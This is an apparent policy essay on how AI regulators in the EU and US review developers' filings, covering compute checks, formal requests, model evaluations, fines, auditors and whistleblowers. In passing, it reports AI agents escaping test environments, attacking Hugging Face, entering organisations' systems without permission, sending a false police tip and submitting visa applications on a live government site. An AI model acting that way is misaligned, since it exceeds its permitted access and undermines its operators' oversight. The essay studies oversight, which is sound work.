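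The rule would also lead some developers to send the authority thousands of pages so that nobody could accuse them of leaving a question unanswered. Others would invent a precise figure when they had only a guess, which would be worse than a vague answer. To prevent this, the authority has to accept "we don't know" when the developer explains what it tried and why that did not answer the question.

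The GPT-5.3-Codex case shows how hard it would be to decide how strict the rule should be. A strict rule would have required the extra safeguards at release, because OpenAI had no definitive test to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A milder rule would have let OpenAI rely on its indirect tests if it gave the authority the full results. The strict rule makes sense if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. The milder one avoids penalising a company for admitting that a measurement doesn't yet exist.

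## Who checks the filings, and in what order?

An authority with a few dozen specialists can't draw up a ledger or send a list of closed questions for every filing. It has to start with checks that take little staff time and move to more intrusive ones only when the first checks leave a question unanswered.

Suppose a developer notifies the EU's AI Office of a model called N. In the notification, the developer reports a training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In the attached documents, it mentions 35 million accelerator-hours and says that "external experts" tested the model. The table follows this filing through eight stages. EU law sets detailed rules only for the last four. The first four are ordinary office work, and an authority could merge or reorder them.

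| Stage | Who acts | What leads to the next stage | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | AI Office | A readable, signed file | A rejected file, by sending a corrected one |
| Missing fields | AI Office | An empty or partial answer | Whether the law requires the field |
| Plausibility | AI Office, with advice from outside scientists | Figures that don't fit together | The reviewer's assumptions |
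| Clarification | AI Office and developer | An answer that leaves the question open | Little, because the talks are informal |
| Formal request | Commission | Insufficient information | The deadline, by asking for more time |
| Model evaluation | AI Office or outside experts | Signs of a breach or a serious risk | The independence of the experts |
| Finding | Commission | A reply that does not change the Commission's view | The evidence and the reasoning |
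| Sanction or correction | Commission | None | The decision, before the EU's Court of Justice |

### From receipt to clarification

The date of receipt decides whether a developer has met a deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. Under it, a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. It doesn't count as received if it is unusable, contains malware or has a signature the Commission can't verify. The sender then gets a reasonable time to fix the problem.

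A developer therefore can't meet a deadline by sending a corrupted file. But a slow acknowledgement could make a developer late even if it filed on time, which may be why the Commission must acknowledge replies to its findings "without delay". These rules may not apply to an ordinary notification such as N's.

Next, a clerk or a program looks for missing fields. N's filing lacks the names of the external experts and the dates of their tests. This check takes minutes because nobody has to judge yet whether the answers are true.

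Incident reports need three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer reported it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. The report would have looked prompt on a form that included only the date of discovery.

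The plausibility check applies the hardware formula: at 10^15 FLOP/s per accelerator and 40% utilisation, 35 million accelerator-hours come to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.4 times what N's developer declared. The two figures would agree only at a utilisation of about 17%, below the usual range. The difference of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold. It could also come from failed experiments and repeated forward passes, which the developer need not count, so the reviewer has reason to ask about the difference but can't yet conclude that the declaration is wrong.

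The AI Office prefers to question developers informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for when the dialogues are not enough. The office has held these talks since August 2025, when developers' duties began but it could not yet enforce them. N's developer could settle the matter in a day by sending a breakdown of the accelerator-hours.

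However, an informal answer may carry less risk for the developer. The AI Act lists the fine for incorrect information alongside the fine for ignoring a formal request, and it is unclear whether the fine for incorrect information also covers something an engineer said on a call. An official who intends to rely on an important answer should probably request it again formally.

### The formal requests of August 2026

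Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel justifies the request. A developer that needs more time can ask for it, with reasons, before the deadline.

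The AI Office gained this power on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), but press accounts of its statement don't include the sending date. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Monday and Mätzler represents the kind of companies that received the requests. The later date was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend.

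Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and the safety and security of models. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 to the copyright requests alone, which would make the total higher. Regnier's count is safer to use because the Commission sent the requests.

According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office could find the missing summaries without testing whether anything was true. In the safety requests, it asked how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

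Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could confuse recipients, because these requests are binding, unlike simple requests about AI systems.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environments. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

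The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests, as cash.ch notes. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* named Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients and reported that the Commission had opened an investigation of them. But the requests described in the article covered the same subjects as the August ones, and a request for information is only a possible first step towards an investigation.

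On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen revealed this to journalists in Lisbon a few days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had answered the earlier requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. The companies had also filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall view, and it had learned of some cases from the press. It now wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

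This is the problem of completeness again. If the Commission asks for a total, it gets a number that later news reports could show to be wrong. But the companies may be unable to give an accurate total because, according to Virkkunen, they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The companies could also object, as some lawyers do, that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to cause legal disputes. The defence is simpler for models released before 2 August 2025, because providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor notes.

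The Commission does not appear to have announced a model evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine since it sent the November questions. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations are possible. The Commission has followed this route before under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Pinsent Masons, it opened a formal investigation into the shopping site AliExpress after assessing the company's risk report, transparency report and answers to formal requests.

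### Testing the model itself

If N's developer gave unsatisfactory answers, the AI Office could examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

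Under the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for source code, model weights and access to the machines that host the model, at any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions in its logs and train the next version of the model to pass them.

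The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object in writing to an expert, but the Commission decides.

Before it had these powers, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. By May 2026, it had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

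An evaluation could show whether N has a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed, but not how much compute its training used, because the finished model contains no reliable record of that. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention entering a developer's premises, and the AI Office's right of inspection covers AI systems, not models. To resolve the gap of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would have to demand the training logs under Article 91 and judge whether they are genuine.

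### Findings, corrections and fines

If the Commission concludes that N's developer probably supplied a false figure, it can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written response of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms, except for the Commission's internal documents and, in rare cases, material that is too sensitive.

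Access to the file matters in a case like this because the reviewer's estimate depends on an assumed utilisation of 40%. An expert for the developer could show that a network fault had kept utilisation at 17% for most of the run. The Commission would then close the case, but could reopen it if the explanation turned out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer, without imposing a fine, to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. A developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments,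 which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If N's developer gave a false figure on 1 March 2027 and the Commission first asked about it in February 2030, it could fine the developer until February 2035. Further requests could extend that to March 2037 at the latest. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their training logs longer than five years.

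The Commission doesn't always have to follow the stages in order. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

### California and New York

California divides the work between two bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives and must review developers' incident reports, and it may also review reports from the public. It can pass these reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The office can't impose a fine, and only the Attorney General can seek one, by suing the developer in civil court, where the developer can contest the facts and the state's reading of the law.

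SB 53 sets few rules for what happens between receipt of a filing and a lawsuit. It contains no equivalent of the EU's power to test a model, and it doesn't specify when the emergency office should refer a doubtful report to the Attorney General, who would have to use general investigative powers such as subpoenas. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the important early choices the state has to make. If the two offices have agreed on criteria, they don't appear to have published them.

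New York's filings go to DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it has experience with confidential filings, though not with AI. New York's Attorney General can sue developers, as California's can. Illinois will send incident reports to its emergency agency and its Attorney General at the same time, so a serious report won't stay only with an office that can't sue.

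### The White House and federal agencies

The federal procedure is newer and much less settled. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were not compromised.

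The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement. The force also warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

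The legal basis for this duty is unclear. Neither account of the statement mentions a statute, and an American president generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. A task force's announcement probably creates no enforceable duty by itself. The Defense Production Act, on which the 2024 federal reporting proposal partly relied, might provide a legal basis, but the task force does not appear to have invoked it. Developers may comply anyway, because the government buys their products and can investigate them under other laws.

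At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting incidents. He does not appear to have published one yet. For now, a developer can inform both the affected agency and the force, roughly as Anthropic did.

On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and may choose to share details of other incidents with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Within about a week, one part of the government described incident reporting as mandatory and another described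 much of it as voluntary.

The practices at least define what a developer should report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking don't count. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

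This definition covers the visa applications even though nobody was hurt. California's narrower definition probably does not, unless the model deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. California's definition is binding but would miss many of the events that the wider, voluntary one covers.

### Four possible checkers

An authority can check filings itself or rely on private auditors, cloud companies or a technical institute. The table compares them on what they can see, what they know, whose interests they depend on and how well they can keep secrets.

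| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's own staff | Strong where the law compels answers | Limited by numbers and pay | Strong, apart from political pressure | Legal duty of secrecy, but many companies' secrets in one place |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract or law provides | Can be high, but the field is small | Weak if the developer chooses them | Depends on the contract and the auditor's security |
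| Cloud companies | Good for machine use, poor for safety practices | High for computing, lower for AI risk | Weak towards large customers | Contracts may restrict disclosure |
| Technical institute | Often depends on developers' consent | High | Good, but at risk if access is voluntary | Good if it has secure facilities |

The authority's own staff are the only checkers who can both compel an answer and act on it, but there are few of them. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. California and New York don't appear to have published comparable figures.

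The scientific panel adds expertise without adding permanent staff. According to the European Commission, its members serve renewable two-year terms and mostly work in universities. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* explains that they may not work for or have a contract with a provider during their term, and that the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Since they have other jobs, they are better suited to advising on difficult cases than to reading every filing.

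Private auditors can spend weeks inside a company and watch whether it follows its own procedures, which an official reading documents can't do. The federal practices recommend outside auditors, and Illinois will require them. But strict independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Of the people who worked on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

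Cloud companies hold useful records of machine time, but some train their own models and would learn a lot from examining a competing customer's training run. An authority can reduce this problem by asking only for totals, such as accelerator-hours per customer, and having its own staff interpret them.

A technical institute can concentrate rare skills and test equipment in one place. By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, while the European Commission was still negotiating over the model. No UK law forces developers to provide such access, so the institute depends on their cooperation and has some reason not to offend them. The European Commission's *Article 84* could be a basis for a similar body in the EU, because it requires the Commission to designate at least one AI testing support structure.

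Developers may also tell an institute more than they would tell an enforcer. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can contain the evidence a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff needs to show what a company knew and when. Developers would soon treat the two bodies alike if the institute passed everything on to the enforcer, but the enforcer could miss serious violations if it passed on nothing. A compromise would be to announce in advance which findings the institute must pass on, such as an immediate danger to life.

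The best checker for a declaration depends on what it claims. Cloud records suit claims about machine time, an institute suits claims about what a model can do, and an auditor suits claims about daily practice, such as weekly reviews of who can access the weights. The authority's staff should keep the formal requests and the final decision, since nobody else is legally accountable for them.

### Choosing what to examine

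In its first requests, the Commission rationed its effort by selecting companies according to risk. It sent the safety questions to the largest companies, where a failure could do the most harm, and the copyright questions to companies with a visible gap in their disclosures. It has not said that it also selects companies at random.

Suppose an authority receives 200 filings a year and has 600 staff-weeks to check them. Looking for missing fields and implausible figures takes half a staff-week per filing, or 100 staff-weeks for all 200. A full review takes 20 staff-weeks, so the remaining 500 are enough for 25 full reviews.

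The authority could give each filing points for warning signs: a figure just below a threshold, two estimates that differ by more than a factor of 2, an unanswered question, or an incident the authority first learned of from the press. It would then review the 15 filings with the most points and draw the other ten at random from the remaining 185. Each of those 185 would have a 5.4% chance of a full review in a given year, and a filer that stayed in this group would have about a 24% chance of at least one full review in five years.

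The ten random reviews of filings with few warning signs are worthwhile because developers will learn what earns points, and an authority that reviewed only high-scoring filings would never find out what its scoring missed. If reviewers found serious errors in two of the ten filings, the best estimate would be that about 37 of the 185 had them. With so few reviews, the true share could be from about 3% to 56%, so the authority should combine several years of results before it changes the scoring.

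There may be only ten or twenty frontier developers, so the authority can review all of them every year. Random selection is then more useful for choosing which statements to check within each filing. As with racks, a reviewer who checks 59 randomly chosen statements will probably find an error if 5% of the filing's statements are wrong. The reviewer should still check every statement on which a legal duty depends, such as N's total compute, because a random draw could easily miss the most important one.

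## Do audits, fines and whistleblowers make filers more honest?

Reviews deter false filings only if a developer loses something when a reviewer finds one. In the simplest economic model of law-breaking, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a filer cares only about money and weighs the gain from a false filing against the fine it can expect. The false filing does not pay if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority detects the falsehood and imposes a fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is the gain. Suppose p is 20%. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $200,000. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover comes to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, so the expected fine is at most €60 million.

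| | California SB 53, one violation | AI Act, turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | €300 million |
| Expected fine at a 20% chance | $200,000 | €60 million |
| Chance needed to deter a gain of 5 million | Even 100% is too low | 1.7% |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $200,000 about every five minutes. If a false filing saves it from a delay that would cost $5 million, it still comes out ahead after paying California's maximum fine of $1 million. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't change that, even if they caught every false filing. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

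The total depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. A developer that repeats one false statement in six documents may have committed one violation or six. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a case under a different law, New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. In October 2026, a court in that state ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that Facebook had made deceptive statements about privacy and other practices. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least five million violations. Meta has said it will appeal. Laws like this cover statements to consumers, so they could apply to a published safety framework but probably not to a confidential filing.

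Nobody has measured the chance of detection for AI filings. For large listed companies in the United States, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that about a third of frauds are detected. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Investors and journalists also watch listed companies, so a 20% chance of detection may be too high an estimate for a confidential compute figure.

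### What the calculation leaves out

Authorities rarely impose the maximum. In 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the EU's privacy law. This was about 1% of Meta's turnover, and the legal maximum was 4%. If the AI Office also fined a quarter of its maximum, the expected fine in the example would fall from €60 million to €15 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting a fine, along with any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or increase the fine.

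Detecting a falsehood is also easier than proving a violation. If California notices 20% of misleading statements but the good-faith defence succeeds in half of those cases, p is only 10%. Delay weakens the deterrent further. For a company that earns 10% a year on its money, an expected fine of €60 million in five years is equivalent to one of about €37 million today.

The formula also omits factors that make honesty more attractive. For example, a developer that has to correct its filing may lose whatever it gained. If detection removes the whole gain, a fine of $20 million, instead of $25 million, is enough to deter a developer that stands to gain $5 million and has a 20% chance of being caught.

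Lost reputation may hurt a company more than the fine, but this seems to depend on whom the company harmed. In a 2008 study of 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that lost reputation cost the companies more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that committed environmental violations lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties, so lost reputation could explain little of the drop. This is probably because investors and customers punish companies that cheat them but care less about harm to others. A false statement about a safety test that business customers rely on might therefore badly hurt a developer's reputation, but a false compute figure in a confidential filing probably wouldn't.

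Finally, fining a company may not deter the people who make its decisions. SB 53's penalty falls on the developer, so a manager could earn a bonus for an early release while shareholders pay the fine. A manager who risked dismissal or prosecution would be more careful, even if the company could easily afford the penalty.

### Lower penalties for filers who come forward

An authority can also learn about a false filing from the filer. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can encourage people to report their own violations by charging them slightly less than the fine they would otherwise expect, and that this barely weakens deterrence.

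Suppose ten developers, each with €10 billion in turnover, have sent the AI Office false figures. The AI Office would catch two of them and fine each €300 million, so each of the ten faces an expected fine of €60 million. If it offers a fine of €59 million to anyone who comes forward, all ten do better by accepting. A developer that is still deciding whether to file falsely now expects to pay €59 million instead of €60 million, so its incentives hardly change. But the AI Office learns about ten false filings instead of two and doesn't have to spend months investigating them. Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that a company that reports early can also start repairing the damage early, which would matter a great deal if someone had stolen a model's weights.

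One objection is that a developer could cause serious harm, confess and get 80% off the fine. The objection is stronger if the authority waives the fine, because a developer who plans to confess would then pay nothing for breaking the rule. A developer could also keep quiet until discovery looked likely. If a journalist's call raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected fine would be €270 million, and the developer would quickly accept the €59 million offer.

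Under its self-reporting policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find a violation through their own systematic checks, report it within 21 days and correct it, normally within 60. The company must come forward before the agency or someone else would have found the violation anyway. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Even when it waives the punitive part, the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

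Disclosures of several AI incidents in 2026 would fail the timing conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed that agents had broken out of test environments only weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out.

### The American offer of leniency

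In November 2026, the US government moved towards leniency for companies that report AI-related attacks. It had taken a harder line a month earlier, when *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

On 13 November, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient, for at least 12 months, with organisations that fall victim to AI-powered cyberattacks (Uren, 2026, *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*). It argued that defences that were adequate a year ago may no longer be, and that strict enforcement could discourage companies from reporting. Uren agrees that punishing victims for outdated defences would be perverse, but would prefer a policy that also pushes them to improve.

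Accounts differ on who would benefit from the legal relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious security incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the task force discussed relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and, separately, national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The statement Uren quotes fits CNA's account better. An AI company could still benefit as the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face was in July, but the relief does not appear to cover a developer whose own agent carried out the attack.

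The force can only make recommendations, so the effect depends on what each agency decides. But even relief limited to victims could make developers more honest. A bank that reports an attack gives the authority an account that the developer didn't write. A developer that expects such reports has less to gain from leaving the incident out.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors can raise the chance of detection if they report what they find. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

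Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the state's pollution control board. Before the trial, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

The trial included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to the research funder 3ie. The researchers placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

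- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for readings that matched these back-checks.

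Under the old system, many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them, but their reports on plants that paid them directly remained unreliable. Honest auditors replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

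The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants, a modest reduction relative to the normal variation between plants. Most of it came from the heaviest polluters. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations, so accurate reports gave these plants the most reason to pollute less.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. An authority that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

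Extra government inspections were less effective. In a related experiment in Gujarat, which the same economists published in 2018, inspecting randomly chosen plants more often hardly reduced average emissions. The board already used its discretionary inspections on the plants it suspected of the worst violations, so the extra visits mostly went to plants with less to find.

### Who will choose the AI auditors?

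Yearly audits under the Illinois law begin in 2028. The law does not appear to have a public body assign auditors or pay them from a common fund, so developers will probably choose and pay their own, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

The White House accord works the same way. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor faces less pressure when it answers to independent directors rather than to the managers whose work it examines, but the company still pays the fee.

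California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have a state agency enrol AI auditors, publish a register of them and accept complaints about their conduct. It is unclear whether the bill has become law. A register would let a developer or an authority avoid auditors with a record of complaints, but it wouldn't change who pays auditors. The people most likely to complain are those who know that an audit was too lenient, and they may all work for the developer or the auditor.

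Having more auditors to choose from could make the problem worse. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State and reported in 2013 that garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars. Customers could easily go elsewhere, so strict garages lost business. If a register helped more auditors enter the market but developers still hired them, developers could likewise leave strict auditors for lenient ones.

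An AI authority could copy most of the Gujarat system. Each large developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the authority could draw an auditor at random from those without recent ties to the company. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement. With only ten or twenty developers and few qualified auditors, the authority might sometimes have just two or three candidates to draw from. The same auditor would then return often and might come to depend on the developer in other ways, such as by hoping for a job there.

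Back-checks would help deter auditors from falsely confirming statements. Suppose a second team rechecks a random 20% of the statements in an audit report. If the auditor has falsely confirmed five statements, the chance that the second team checks at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. An auditor with several clients could lose all of them if one false confirmation were discovered, and so would risk more than the developer.

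Some statements in AI filings are easy to recheck. A second team can add up the accelerator logs again or repeat a safety test on the same saved version of a model. Daily practices, such as reviewing the access list, are harder to recheck because nobody can observe them afterwards. The second team would see the same records as the first, so if the developer had invented them, both teams could confirm the same falsehood, while someone who was there at the time would know that the reviews hadn't happened.

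### What insiders can reveal

An employee may know about a data hall that isn't on any list, or remember the meeting where a manager decided to leave it out. Records can show that two figures conflict, but seldom why. An insider can often explain the conflict and tell the authority which documents to request, including ones it didn't know existed.

Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer who sees 5,000 accelerators missing from her company's filing may not know that a colleague declared them under another company's name. The authority has to check the claim, but it can start at a specific address instead of searching a whole country.

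SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting or using contracts to stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Reports can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received.

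These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an accountant who finds an invoice for an undeclared site, or a contractor who installs the machines. The accountant has some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the government. But it wouldn't normally protect an employee who reported a danger that broke no rule.

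In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects a wide group, including contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and under certain conditions they may go to the press. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases. The AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025, and the Act's protection began to apply on 2 August 2026.

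Many of the people who know how a frontier model was trained work in San Francisco. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer employed there probably can't use it against an American employer. The engineer could send the AI Office the missing compute figure but would have to rely on American law if the company fired them for it.

In the best-known study of how often insiders expose fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They credited employees with 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

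Insiders played a larger role in the 1,921 fraud cases covered by a 2024 survey from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and about half the tips came from employees, whereas external audits exposed 3%. But most of those cases involved people stealing from their employer, so reporting them helped the company instead of putting it at risk of a fine, as reporting a false filing does.

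Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward. Even if California paid whistleblowers 30% of each fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can, the maximum fine for one violation would earn them only $300,000. A researcher at a leading AI company could lose far more than that in salary and shares.

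A falsehood is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose 50 people know about an undeclared data hall and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If only two people know that a utilisation figure was invented, the chance is about 2%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance for the data hall could be much lower, but hiding it should still be riskier than inventing the figure.

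The authority has a 20% chance of finding the data hall by itself. With the 39% chance of a report, the overall chance of detection rises to about 52%. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, the expected EU fine rises from €60 million to about €155 million. The expected California fine rises from $200,000 to about $520,000, which is still only about 14 minutes of revenue for the developer that takes in $20 billion a year.
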